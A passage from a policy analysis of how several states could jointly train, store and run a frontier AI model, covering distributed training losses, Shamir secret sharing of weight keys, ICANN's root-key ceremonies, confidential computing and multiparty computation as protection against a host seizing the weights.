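The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs the closest thing to a joint project in operation. Its *Project Tapestry* reports that on 1 September 2026 it completed a first test with four sites: BharatGen in India, Monash University and a second site in Australia, and one in Virginia. The sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, while keeping their training data on site. The partners have no common employer, hardware or legal system, which makes their situation much closer to that of several states than anything Google has tried.

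The results were more mixed than Google's. With the same total amount of training, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of updates from its partner. When a site lost its connection, the others kept training with the last update they had.

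The Indian result matters most for a project among states of unequal size. The best-equipped site gains little from the others, and if the synchroniser gives more weight to sites that process more text, as Google's does, that site also has the most influence over the model. Members could correct for this by giving every site the same number of chips or by slowing the faster sites, but either choice wastes hardware.

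Tapestry remains small. Its next stage, from September to November 2026, was to move from two sites at a time to many. The coalition plans to begin a frontier-scale effort in summer 2027, but only if it finds enough money, data and chips. It also promises each partner the right to make and own a version of the shared model. That makes Tapestry an equal-copy design, although the AI Alliance developed it to protect data and independence, not to guard against seizure.

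### How much computing several sites waste

Rahman built a simulator that estimates how much of a distributed run's computing is useful. He was interested in whether developers could hide training from regulators, so his sites are tiny, with about 16 chips each and household internet connections. The formula underneath applies to larger sites as well:

useful share = merging loss × compression loss × drift loss

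Each factor is a number between 0 and 1. The merging factor falls slowly as the sites merge less often. For a model with 250 billion weights it is 1 − 0.05 × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between merges, which gives about 93% for a merge every 24 steps and 91% for one every 50. The compression factor is 99%, even when the sites shrink their updates 150-fold. The drift factor accounts for sites learning from different data and reaching different solutions, whose average may be worse than any one of them. It ranges from 90% down to 15%, so drift accounts for most of the loss. This loss increases with the number of sites but decreases as the model grows.

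In the simulator, two sites connected at 100 megabits per second kept 80% of their effective computing power, seven sites kept 60% and 34 sites kept 37%. The same amount of useful training cost about three times as much as in one place. At 1 gigabit per second, 16 sites could merge every second step and keep 82%. The members of a joint project could afford much faster connections, though their model would also be much larger.

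Google's eight groups, by contrast, lost almost nothing. Rahman says his extrapolations are typically pessimistic, and he fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 sites. Google compared quality only on models with up to 9 billion weights. Until someone publishes results from a larger run, a project with seven or eight sites should probably plan for losses between nothing and 40%. With a 40% loss, it would need two-thirds more chips than a single site.

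Other work supports keeping the number of sites low. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained models of up to a billion weights on as many as 128 groups of chips. DiLoCo sometimes beat ordinary training with a few groups, but fell further behind with more groups or longer training between merges. Their method, IsoLoCo, evens out the merged update so that a few strong directions do not dominate it. This recovered much of the difference, especially with many groups. A joint project with five or eight national sites would be at the favourable end of that range. If thirty members each insisted on a site, the choice of method would matter far more.

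### A full copy at every site

All these methods are data-parallel, so every site holds a complete copy of the weights throughout training. The synchroniser also keeps the merged model, and a site that returns after a long breakdown gets a fresh copy from another site. At 10 seconds a step, every fragment of a site's copy has been merged within the past few minutes.

This helps an equal-copy design, because every host gets the half-trained model as well as the finished ones. If one of eight equal hosts seized its site, the other seven would still have the model and seven-eighths of the compute. If the synchroniser stood on the seizing state's territory, they could set up a new one, and they might lose less than a day.

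The host would also have the model, an eighth of the compute, and any chips it owns outside the project. Like the balance of 1946, this works best among states of similar size. Under MacAskill's division, the American side could add some of its 1.4 million other chips and pull ahead within weeks.

Data-parallel training is a serious problem for a joint-lock design because it puts a copy of the weights in the memory of every host's chips. Locking the finished weights protects little if each host could already read its copy on the last day of training. Data-parallel training is compatible with a joint lock only if the chips themselves can hide the weights from the hosts.

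### Giving each country some of the layers

Pipeline-parallel training divides the model itself. A large model consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. With four sites, the first holds the first quarter of the layers, runs a batch of text through them and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the second site, which does the same with the next quarter. The last site measures the error, and the corrections travel back through the sites in reverse order. No site needs to hold the whole model, though this may not keep a host from learning the rest.

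The traffic depends on the amount of training text. Suppose the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, a plausible width for a large model. Each token then sends 20 kilobytes across every border link, and the corrections send the same amount back. If the members train on 10 trillion tokens over 100 days, every border link has to carry about 185 gigabits per second continuously in each direction, compared with 67 gigabits per second for the fragments in the earlier example.

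The sites cannot save communication here by merging less often, as DiLoCo does, because the second site has nothing to work on until the first site's results arrive. The members could compress the activations, but this would reduce quality at every border. In Rahman's model, with conservative assumptions, compression alone would leave eight sites in a row with the equivalent of only about 56% of their computing. Two sites would lose much less.

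Delay between sites is a fairly small problem. Light in fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chain of four sites, each 1,000 kilometres from the next, adds about 30 milliseconds to each batch's trip through the model and back. The first site can start on the next batch while the previous one is still travelling, so the chips mostly stay busy, apart from gaps when the pipeline fills and empties.

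If one of eight data-parallel sites goes offline, the others can keep training, whereas losing one of four pipeline sites stops training because no other site has its layers. Engineers would consider this a serious defect, but a member that wanted a veto might see it as an advantage, since any host could halt training by switching off its own site. However, if one member seized its site and the others had no spare copy of its layers, they could lose the whole run. Keeping spare copies would protect the run but put more of the model in more places.

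### What pooling would do for Europe

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele studied three obstacles to training leading models in Europe: electricity, chips and politics. They conclude that distributed training eases the problems with electricity and politics. Grid operators are typically more willing to promise power to several smaller sites than to one multi-gigawatt site, and applications can go through different national queues at the same time. A distributed run can also free grid capacity by cutting its power use at one site when the local grid is short. Politically, more states would benefit from hosting, and countries outside the EU could join more easily. The EU could build on the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which already buys and runs shared supercomputers.

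Pooling compute does not add chips. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect Europe to have about 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030, counting all confirmed and likely plans, against at least 19.4 million in the United States. If all the European plans are built, the American lead would shrink from about elevenfold to about sixfold. They name a shortage of European capital as the main cause of Europe's lag, which distributed training does not fix.

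Pooling would let Europe's existing chips work on one model. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training typically achieves around a third of that. At that rate, a quarter of Europe's early-2026 stock would deliver roughly 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. If the sites wasted 40% of their computing, as in Rahman's seven-site case, the total would fall to about 5 × 10²⁵, somewhat below that estimate. Losses from distance could therefore decide whether the members match a leading model of 2025, but the harder part would be getting a quarter of the continent's AI chips away from their present users.

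The study recommends that the EU survey spare grid capacity and cross-border fibre, prepare a list of approved sites, speed up and align permits, and clarify how data-protection and sovereignty rules apply to training traffic between member states. These steps would also help a project focused mainly on custody. Each new host state would receive a site and, under data-parallel training, a full copy of the model.

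### Paying for every member's share of the work

Bandwidth aside, joint projects among states cost more than national ones, partly because each government wants contracts for its own companies in proportion to what it pays, even where another member could do the work more cheaply. The Eurofighter Typhoon, which Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built together, has a final assembly line in each of the four countries. The partners set their shares of the work by the number of aircraft each planned to buy. When Germany cut its order in the 1990s, the partners had to renegotiate them.

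Britain's National Audit Office, in *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), found that the cost of each British aircraft had risen by about 75%, while the number on order had fallen from 232 to 160. This is better read as a warning about large joint programmes than as a measure of what work-sharing costs, because much of the increase came from delays and smaller orders, which also affect purely national aircraft.

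An AI project has less work to share out than an aircraft project. Only a few companies can make the chips, so no member could insist on making its share of them. In Rahman's cost estimates, chips account for about half the price of a finished cluster, and the surrounding servers and networking make up the rest. Governments could still bargain over the servers and networking, as well as buildings and power contracts. Building in several places also wastes less than it would for an aircraft, because every cluster needs its own hall and power supply wherever it stands.

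The quarrel over shares could still return in a form that aircraft partners never faced. More sites or chips would bring a member jobs and contracts, and also a stronger position if the project broke up. Every host in a data-parallel project gets the same weights, so members' shares differ in compute. A government could present a demand for compute as industrial policy, and its partners would have trouble telling whether it wanted the jobs or the stronger position.

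## Can stored weights be locked so that several states must agree to open them?

Stored weights can be locked so that several states must agree to open them. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a secret among several holders so that a chosen number of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing. A footnote to MacAskill's plan gives this method as one way to require six of nine founders to agree before anyone can read the model. The lock does not protect weights that the members have opened to run the model, or a copy that a host kept from training.

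### A secret in five shares

The method began as an answer to a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. This would take 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) replaces the padlocks with a mathematical curve that encodes the secret.

Three points determine a parabola, so someone who knows only two points cannot tell which parabola they came from. Suppose the secret is 42 and any three of five states should be able to recover it. A dealer, meaning whoever sets up the scheme, picks two random numbers, here 7 and 5, and writes

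f(x) = 42 + 7x + 5x²

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so the dealer divides each result by 97 and keeps the remainder. State 1 receives f(1), state 2 receives f(2), and so on.

| State | f(x) | Share (remainder after dividing by 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 54 |
| 2 | 76 | 76 |
| 3 | 108 | 11 |
| 4 | 150 | 53 |
| 5 | 202 | 8 |

The dealer then destroys the formula. When states 1, 2 and 3 want the secret back, they compute

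3 × 54 − 3 × 76 + 11 = −55

and −55 + 97 = 42. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which states have turned up, so everybody can know them. Another trio would use other multipliers and get the same answer.

If only states 1 and 2 combine their shares, they can work out that the secret is the third share minus 66. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 96, and each possibility gives a different secret. If it were 12, the secret would be 43. Because the dealer chose 7 and 5 at random, all 97 secrets are equally likely. A faster computer would not help the two states, because their shares tell them nothing about the secret. A real scheme uses far more than 97 possibilities, because anyone could try 97 by hand.

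### Dividing the weights or dividing a key

The members could split the weights themselves into secret shares, each as large as the model. For a trillion one-byte weights, each of the nine founders would store a terabyte, and opening the model would require combining six terabytes.

It is easier to encrypt the weights once, with a standard cipher such as AES, and divide only the key. An AES key is at most 32 bytes long, so a share fits on a smart card or a slip of paper. Every founder can also keep a copy of the encrypted file, so a host cannot destroy the model by wiping its own machines.

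Dividing the key instead of the weights has drawbacks. Divided weights stay secret however much computing power a thief has, whereas encrypted weights stay secret only while the cipher holds. A 32-byte share of the key is also easier to steal unnoticed, because a spy can photograph it, while copying a terabyte takes time and may set off an alarm. Anyone who has seen the whole key once can later open any copy of the file. Most projects would probably still choose to divide the key, because the ciphers are good enough, but they should also guard the encrypted file.

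The dealer, the machine that creates the key, is a more awkward problem because whoever controls it could keep the key. The founders can avoid this by creating the key together. Each founder makes up its own random formula, sends every founder one share of it, and adds up the shares it receives. The totals are shares of a combined secret that nobody has ever seen. The same procedure can produce a public key, which anyone can use to lock a file but not to open one.

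The training site would then encrypt the weights with a fresh AES key, encrypt that key with the founders' public key, and erase both the AES key and the unencrypted weights. The other members have to trust that the site erased them, because the encryption cannot prove that anyone deleted a file. With data-parallel training, they have to trust every host, since each one had a full copy of the weights.

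### Cheats, thieves and departing members

If state 3 in the example reports 12 instead of 11, the group calculates 43, which does not unlock the weights, and the other states cannot tell who lied. State 3 knows its true share and has heard the other two shares, so it alone can work out that the secret is 42.

A fourth share makes it possible to detect the lie. On any parabola, f(4) − 3f(3) + 3f(2) − f(1) is 0. The true shares give 53 − 33 + 228 − 54 = 194, which is twice 97 and so counts as 0. Replacing the true 11 with the false 12 gives 191, which leaves a remainder of 94 when divided by 97. A fifth share makes it possible to identify who lied. When six of nine founders must agree, detecting a single liar takes seven shares and identifying it takes eight.

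Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check its share without gathering extra ones. In one version, the dealer publishes g⁴², g⁷ and g⁵, where g is a number in a system whose exponents also wrap round at 97. State 2 checks that

g⁴² × (g⁷)² × (g⁵)⁴ = g⁷⁶

and so knows that 76 is its correct share. The others can run the same check on whatever state 2 reports later. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows how to work back from g⁴² to 42 on an ordinary computer, though a large quantum computer could do it.

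Thieves may also collect shares slowly, stealing one this year and another in five years. Shamir therefore recommended changing the shares often without changing the secret. The holders add a random formula whose value at zero is zero, say 3x + 10x². The first three shares become 67, 25 and 13, and 3 × 67 − 3 × 25 + 13 = 139, which still leaves the secret, 42, when divided by 97. A thief who combines state 1's old share with the two new ones gets 3 × 54 − 3 × 25 + 13 = 100, which leaves 3 instead of the secret.

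Refreshing the shares works only if the holders destroy their old ones. In a six-of-nine scheme, the old shares can still open the file until at least four holders have destroyed theirs.

The same technique handles changes of membership. A tenth founder can receive f(10) without changing anyone else's share, but six of ten is only 60%, so a project that wanted to keep a two-thirds threshold would need a new formula that requires seven shares. Departures are harder because, as Shamir noted, a departing holder's share is gone only when that holder can no longer access it, and a government leaving in anger is unlikely to prove that. The remaining founders can refresh their shares without it, so that its old share no longer works with theirs, but the government would still have its copy of the encrypted file.

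### Opening a file without rebuilding the key

Even when six honest founders meet, the ordinary method ends with the whole key in one machine. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes threshold schemes, which avoid this by letting several parties decrypt data together "without combining the private/secret key in any single place". NIST is the United States' standards agency.

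The five-state example shows how this can work. Suppose that opening a locked file takes the number c⁴², where c comes with the file. State 1 sends c⁵⁴, state 2 sends c⁷⁶ and state 3 sends c¹¹. The group then computes

(c⁵⁴)³ × c¹¹ ÷ (c⁷⁶)³ = c⁻⁵⁵ = c⁴²

because the exponents wrap round at 97. Nobody has sent a share, and nobody has seen 42. This matters for a project with several models locked under one key, because the founders can open last year's model without giving anyone the means to open this year's.

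These schemes do not yet have a government standard. NIST published drafts of its call for them in 2023 and 2025 and the final version in January 2026. Submissions should include specifications, open-source code and performance tests. The call covers decryption with RSA, AES and ML-KEM, a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM matters because a spy could copy an encrypted file today and decrypt it once quantum computers are powerful enough, though the model may be worth little by then.

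By mid-October 2026, NIST had received 60 preliminary submissions in three rounds. About 40 deal with digital signatures and only seven with public-key encryption, which a weights lock would use. NIST had not set a deadline for the full versions. Founders starting a project in 2027 would therefore have to choose and review their own scheme, or use plain Shamir shares and accept that the key will briefly exist on one machine.

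### The key to the internet's root

Every three months since 2010, a quorum of people from many countries has unlocked the cryptographic key at the root of the domain name system. Computers use this system to turn names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures, which all depend on that key, let them check that the answers are genuine. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, looks after the key through its affiliate PTI, which performs a set of functions known as IANA.

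Each ceremony takes place at a guarded site in either El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia. One safe holds a laptop and two hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that sign with the key without releasing it. Another holds smart cards in deposit boxes, as one of the key holders explains in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). For each site, seven outsiders called crypto officers each have the physical key to one box, and three of them must be present to switch on a module.

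IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) bars anyone affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone, from serving as an officer. It also requires enough officers to stay for as long as the module is active. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the policy, so security depends on who can reach the cards.

The backups have a stricter lock, of the kind a joint AI project would need. ICANN encrypts them with a short storage key and divides that key among seven further people, any five of whom can rebuild it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

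IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 crypto officers from 13 countries, only one of whom is American. Of the seven people who share the storage key, two are American and one is Chinese, so the five non-Americans could rebuild it without either American. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script, logs and camera footage of the August 2026 ceremony for anyone to check.

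People from many countries have run this quorum routinely for 16 years. That is weaker evidence that governments could do the same, because the holders are volunteers from the technical community and none of them would gain much by refusing to come.

The ceremonies also show how an operator can get round a quorum. In February 2020, the lock on one safe failed the day before a ceremony, and a locksmith spent two days drilling it open using the manufacturer's instructions. Two months later, during the pandemic, four holders sent their box keys to ICANN staff, who stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). ICANN had also considered drilling the boxes. When it put these options to a mailing list, Sergey Myasoedov replied that using the cards without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement.

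IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the boxes, on film, if the officers cannot attend before the current signatures expire. The policy requires each building to hold everything needed to switch on the modules. The quorum therefore stops a rogue employee, but it would not stop ICANN, or the US government if it took over the site.

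Both sites are in the United States because ICANN's *Naming Function Agreement* (2016), in its July draft, required all primary operations and systems to stay there. Some network engineers have asked for a site abroad, but none of the four recommendations in ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025) concerned location. In 2008 the US government considered a design, shown in *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, in which several organisations would each hold a share of the root key itself, but ICANN ended up managing the key alone.

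The internet can tolerate this better than an AI project could. A false signature made with the root key would be visible, and engineers could replace the key, although the current replacement has taken several years. Replacing stolen weights would not stop the thief from using them. Founders of a joint project should therefore keep their shares in their own countries instead of in boxes at the host's site, and they should not write an emergency procedure that lets the host open the weights without them. The drawback is that nobody could recover the model if too many shares were lost.

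### Six of nine

With nine founders and a two-thirds rule, any six can open the weights and any four can prevent it. The weights can still be opened if three shares are lost. The four founders that MacAskill chose for their place in the chip supply chain are just enough to prevent the weights from being opened. The five English-speaking founders would need one more founder to open them.

The United States is one of nine founders, and any six can open the model, so the other eight can do so without it. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 exclude the United States. The other eight together hold 15% of the equity, while the United States holds 52%.

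The lock does not match the voting rules in MacAskill's plan. Deploying a model takes two-thirds of the votes, and the other members together hold at most 48% without the United States. Six smaller founders could still open the model against a lawful vote and run it on the half of the project's chips that are outside American territory. MacAskill presents the lock as a guard against American defection, but it would also let the others defect.

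If any six of the nine founders could open the weights, an American government would probably ask for a veto. The founders could provide one by making the key the sum of two random numbers, giving the first to the United States, and dividing the second among the other eight so that any five can recover it. Opening the weights would still take six founders, but one of them would always have to be the United States. That would protect the American investment, but it would also let Washington shut its partners out of a model they had paid for, much as it did to foreign customers in June 2026. I don't see a version of the lock that prevents this and also stops the other founders from opening the weights without American consent.

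 Either the other eight can open the model together, or the United States can stop them alone.

Allocating key shares in proportion to money would be worse. Shamir's scheme lets one holder have several shares, such as a company president who can sign alone. If the nine founders received one share for each percentage point of equity, the United States would have 52 of the 67 shares. Two-thirds is only 45, so it could open the lock alone.

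### What outsiders would have to steal

The same choice of numbers decides how hard the model is to steal. Assume, purely for illustration, that each founder has a 5% chance of a break-in during the years when the model is worth stealing, and that the break-ins are independent. If all nine founders hold full copies, the chance that at least one leaks is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

If the states hold shares and any six can open the file, thieves must break in successfully six times. The chance of that is about 1.15 in a million.

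Founders can also lose shares through fire, administrative mistakes or a change of government. The last column of the table below assumes that each founder independently has a 5% chance of losing all its shares.

| Founders needed to open | Founders who can block | Chance that thieves get enough | Chance that losses lock everyone out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full copies) | 9 | 37% | 1 in 500 billion |
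| 5 | 5 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 in 39 million | 1 in 120 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 in 500 billion | 37% |

If opening the weights takes five of nine key shares, a thief must steal five, and the founders lose access permanently only if five go missing. Shamir suggested this setting for keeping keys both safe and recoverable. If it takes six, losing four shares is enough to lock the founders out, so loss is a much bigger risk than theft. A yearly inventory like IANA's would reduce that risk, because the founders could replace a missing share while at least six remained.

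MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, lists weaker information security as a possible drawback of involving more countries. This is true if each country holds a full copy of the weights, since every copy is another target. If the lock takes two-thirds of the shares to open, adding holders also raises the number of shares thieves need, so stealing enough of them need not become easier.

The one-in-a-million figure is far too optimistic because break-ins at nine governments would not be independent. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the model would attack all nine at once and reuse whatever worked. The founders might buy their vaults from the same company or hire the same contractor to install them. If there were a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that opened every vault, the risk of theft would be at least 1%, however many shares the lock required.

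Five of the nine founders also share intelligence with one another. Suppose a single break-in, again with a 5% chance, exposed the shares of all five. The thieves would then need only one of the other four, and their chance of success would be

0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁴) = 0.9%

or about one in 110, some 8,000 times higher than before. On the same assumption, full copies would leak 23% of the time, so the lock would still be about 24 times safer. Founders could reduce the overlap by using different equipment and keeping their shares off any network. Frequent refreshing would also help, since thieves would have to complete all their break-ins between one refresh and the next.

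### When the members open the file

Once six founders agree to open the weights, a machine on some host's territory decrypts them. That host could then copy a terabyte in 80 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. The founders could respond by refreshing their shares, changing the key or expelling the host, but these measures affect only the locked file and would not recover the copy.

Shamir's own example avoids the problem only by trusting a machine. Three executives insert their cards into a device that rebuilds the company's signing key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. A host could likewise promise to destroy the weights after each use, but its partners could not check that it had. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both preventing model theft and sharing control of models as open problems.

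ICANN's modules protect the root key better because it never leaves them. Signing is a small calculation that a sealed module can do while the officers wait. A model with a trillion weights needs many chips working together, and its users would want it available around the clock. The founders could not meet to approve each query, so in practice they would agree once and leave the weights unlocked, unless the chips could run the model while hiding the weights from their host.

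The lock is therefore most useful for models that nobody is running, such as backups, snapshots saved during a pause in training, and a finished model that the members have decided not to use yet. A host that seized its site while the only copies were locked would get the chips and an unreadable file. It would then have to persuade five other founders to help unlock the file or train its own model.

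## Can a model be trained or run while no host holds a readable copy?

Current AI chips can run a large model while hiding its weights from the machines' operators, and they lose only a few percent of their speed. But the chips are in the host's own building, where a determined state could attack them. Cryptographic methods don't require trust in the hardware, but they are still thousands of times too slow for everyday use. Giving each country only some of the model's layers takes less computation, but it works only if a host cannot easily relearn the layers it lacks.

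### Chips that hide the weights from their operator

A processor with confidential computing encrypts a running program's memory with keys that the machine's operator never receives. It also signs a statement of which software it is running, so that outsiders can check the machine before sending it secrets, a process called attestation. Intel's version, TDX, covers the main processor, and Nvidia has extended the idea to its AI chips. Together they encrypt the machine's main memory and the links between its chips, and stop the operator from reading the memory on the AI chips.

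In a joint project with a six-of-nine lock, the steps might be as follows.

1. The founders agree on the software that will run the model and record its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The host starts a machine in confidential mode. The processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The AI chips add a signed report of their own.
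3. Each founder checks the signatures and the fingerprint. If six are satisfied, each sends the machine its part of the decryption, under the threshold scheme, in a form that only that machine can read.
4. The machine combines the parts inside its protected memory, decrypts the weights and starts answering questions.

The host would supply the power and repair the machines without being able to read the model. Reuel and colleagues called this use of the technology hypothetical in 2025. The founders would have to examine the software closely, because one overlooked command that copies out the weights would undo the protection. Every bug fix would change the software's fingerprint, so six founders would have to approve the software again.

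Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows models down. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells the technology. They ran the same models on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, first with the protection on and then with it off. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 3% of its speed on eight chips and 1.5% on four. With short answers the loss rose to 14%. A smaller model lost 34% to 39% on software not adapted to confidential mode.

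The losses come from communication, since the chips calculate as fast as before. Each instruction that the main processor sends to an AI chip travels through an encrypted channel and takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. Ordinary software sends roughly 180 instructions for every token, so engineers bundle them to incur the delay once. The chips also encrypt what they send each other, which reduces the bandwidth between them by 10% to 18%, and no software can remove this loss. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly steady loss of throughput on an older Nvidia chip as well.

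A trillion weights at one byte each would fit in one such machine, which has about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory across its eight chips. The members could therefore run many separate copies of a leading model confidentially, each on its own machine.

Training is harder. On eight chips, Asad and Grunseid found a loss of 10% to 13%, because training involves more traffic between chips. They did not measure training across several machines, and a leading model needs thousands. In confidential mode, a chip cannot send data directly to a chip in another machine. The data has to go through both machines' main processors, along an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second, a fifth of the capacity of a 400-gigabit link. A new hardware standard, TDISP, should remove this detour, but it wasn't yet available on the machines they tested. Confidential mode also disables Nvidia's tools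 for timing and tracing programs, because they could leak protected data, which would make a faulty training run harder to diagnose.

Training in several countries adds one more machine to protect, the synchroniser that merges the sites' copies of the model. It would be fairly easy to run in confidential mode, because it uses ordinary processors and sends data only once per step.

### The host owns the building

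Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection works and measured only its overhead. Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated this kind of protection, and chip makers have generally not promised to stop physical attacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Reuel and colleagues report that few independent researchers have tested the protections on AI chips, and that earlier tests of similar features on ordinary processors found many weaknesses.

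A cloud provider that attacked its own machines would risk its business, but a host state that had already seized the site would have little left to lose. It could take the machines to a government laboratory and spend months trying to break into them. It would need to break into only one, since every machine that runs the model holds the same weights.

Theft by the host falls outside the usual assumptions about protecting model weights. In 2024 RAND set out five security levels for weights, graded by the attacker a site should withstand. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 5 to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considered insiders, such as a bribed engineer, but its levels assume that whoever runs the site wants to keep the weights in and will therefore screen staff, lock doors and investigate alarms. A host that wants to steal the weights controls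 these safeguards. A joint project could therefore meet level 5 against every foreign intelligence service and still lose its weights to the host government.

Engineers make some devices harder to open by putting them in an enclosure that detects drilling or cutting and erases the keys inside. Reuel and colleagues note that such enclosures are difficult to fit to AI chips, which need strong cooling and very fast connections to neighbouring chips. They also note that there is little evidence of how well the enclosures work in practice.

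Attestation also depends on the manufacturer. The founders accept a machine because Intel and Nvidia vouch for its keys, and both are American companies. If the United States were the host, it might order them to vouch for a machine that was not confidential, and the companies might comply as quickly as Anthropic did in June 2026. The founders could reduce this risk by requiring signatures from chip makers in two countries, but American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips.

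Confidential computing protects model weights much better against a host's ordinary officials than against its intelligence service. Police who took over the building couldn't simply copy the weights to a drive. A small host without a specialised laboratory might need a long time to extract them, while the United States or China might not. If the host kept the machines running, it could also go on using the model through the approved software, unless the software needed the other members' continuing permission to run.

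### Computing on numbers that nobody can read

Secure multiparty computation protects the weights mathematically, so a host can take its machines apart and find nothing useful. Suppose a model has a weight of 7, and two states hold it as 60 and 44. These add up to 104, which counts as 7 because totals wrap round at 97, as in the previous section. A user sends the input 5. The first state computes 60 × 5 = 300, which wraps to 9, and the second computes 44 × 5 = 220, which wraps to 26. Adding the results gives 9 + 26 = 35, which is 7 × 5, and neither state has seen the weight.

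However, anyone who sees both the input and the result can divide 35 by 5 and recover the weight, so the states must keep every intermediate result split until the final answer. This takes much more work, because multiplying two split numbers requires the states to exchange messages and use up random numbers they prepared beforehand. Comparing numbers, for example to replace negative values with zero, takes even more preparation, and a language model does this constantly.

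*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes what seems to be the fastest published system for language models of this type. It uses two servers, each with one workstation AI chip. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, one pass over a 64-token input took 10.6 seconds and consumed 160 gigabytes of single-use random material. The times for passes over 16, 32 and 64 tokens lie on a straight line, which implies about 4.8 seconds for each further token. Asad and Grunseid measured a different model of the same size in ordinary use.

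| Method, model with 8 billion weights | Time for each further token | Requests served at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary running, one B200 chip | 5.5 milliseconds | 64 |
| Confidential computing, unadapted software | 8.3 milliseconds | 64 |
| Secure two-party computation, two workstation chips | about 4,800 milliseconds | 1 |

Each user would wait nearly 900 times longer, and the chips would produce over 50,000 times fewer tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates the slowdown, because the B200 is the faster chip and Ma and colleagues did not try to serve many requests together. But three other factors would make a real project slower than their test.

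- **The weights.** Their system hides the user's question and treats the model as public by default. Hiding the weights as well would add work to every multiplication.
- **Distance.** They calculated the effect for BERT, a small older language model. A pass that took 1.1 seconds in the test would take 9.9 seconds over a link of 400 megabytes per second with a 4-millisecond round trip, which corresponds to sites about 400 kilometres apart.
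- **Size.** If the costs grew in proportion to the number of weights, a pass through a trillion-weight model would take 22 minutes and use up 20 terabytes of random material.

Speeds have improved a great deal. *FESC* (2026) cites an earlier system, PUMA, whose title includes the claim of running LLaMA-7B "in five minutes", and Ma and colleagues ran the same model on 64 tokens in 9 seconds. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough. Such a system would need to be another thousand times faster before it could serve the public.

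Homomorphic encryption would allow a single host to do all the work. The host would hold only encrypted weights, compute on them directly, and get an encrypted answer that it could not read. The founders would then decrypt each answer together under the threshold scheme, so they could refuse to decrypt any single answer. Speeds for large language models are harder to find. Ma and colleagues tested BOLT, which combines the two cryptographic methods, and it took five to six minutes for a single pass through BERT on ordinary processors. Reuel and colleagues put the slowdown from encrypted methods at about a hundredfold, based on research up to 2023, but the test on Llama suggests a much larger slowdown for language models.

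Training is even further from being practical. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pencil*, adapted an image model with 23 million weights to a new task in under eight hours, which was fast for the field. A trillion-weight model is more than 40,000 times larger. Their method also wouldn't keep the weights secret from every member, because one party learns them after every step. They point out that in most multiparty training systems, two servers that secretly cooperate can break the protection. A project with nine founders would want protection against five cooperating members, but the computation gets slower as that number rises.

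Even at these speeds, the members might use the method to examine a locked model before deciding whether to open it. At 22 minutes a pass, they could get one-token answers to about 65 short questions a day.

### Giving each host only part of the model

Hosts can divide a model's layers among themselves, as in pipeline-parallel training, without any special mathematics. Reuel and colleagues trace the use of this idea for shared control to Martic and colleagues, who in 2018 called it model splitting and asked how much computing one party would need to rebuild the whole model from its own part.

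A host that seized its site would keep its own layers fixed and train new ones to replace the rest. The training data and methods would probably be known to every member, so the seizer would only need computing power. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, describe a ratio that measures the protection:

excludability = computing needed to recover the model ÷ computing needed to train it from scratch

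The stolen layers save a thief 90% of the cost if the ratio is 0.1, and nothing if it is 1.

In a plain split, the ratio depends on how many layers a host has, and the layers are unlikely to be evenly distributed. Each layer takes about the same amount of work, so a host with half of the project's compute has to run about half of the layers or leave chips idle. Under MacAskill's division, the United States would lack only half of the model. It would also have a record of every result its sites had sent to the foreign layers and received back, which would be useful for training replacements.

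### Layers that stop fitting together

Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research wanted strangers on the internet to train and run a model together without any of them being able to obtain the whole model. If each participant holds a few layers, an attacker can leave and rejoin under new names until it has collected them all. Their defence is to keep changing the layers so that pieces collected at different times don't work together.

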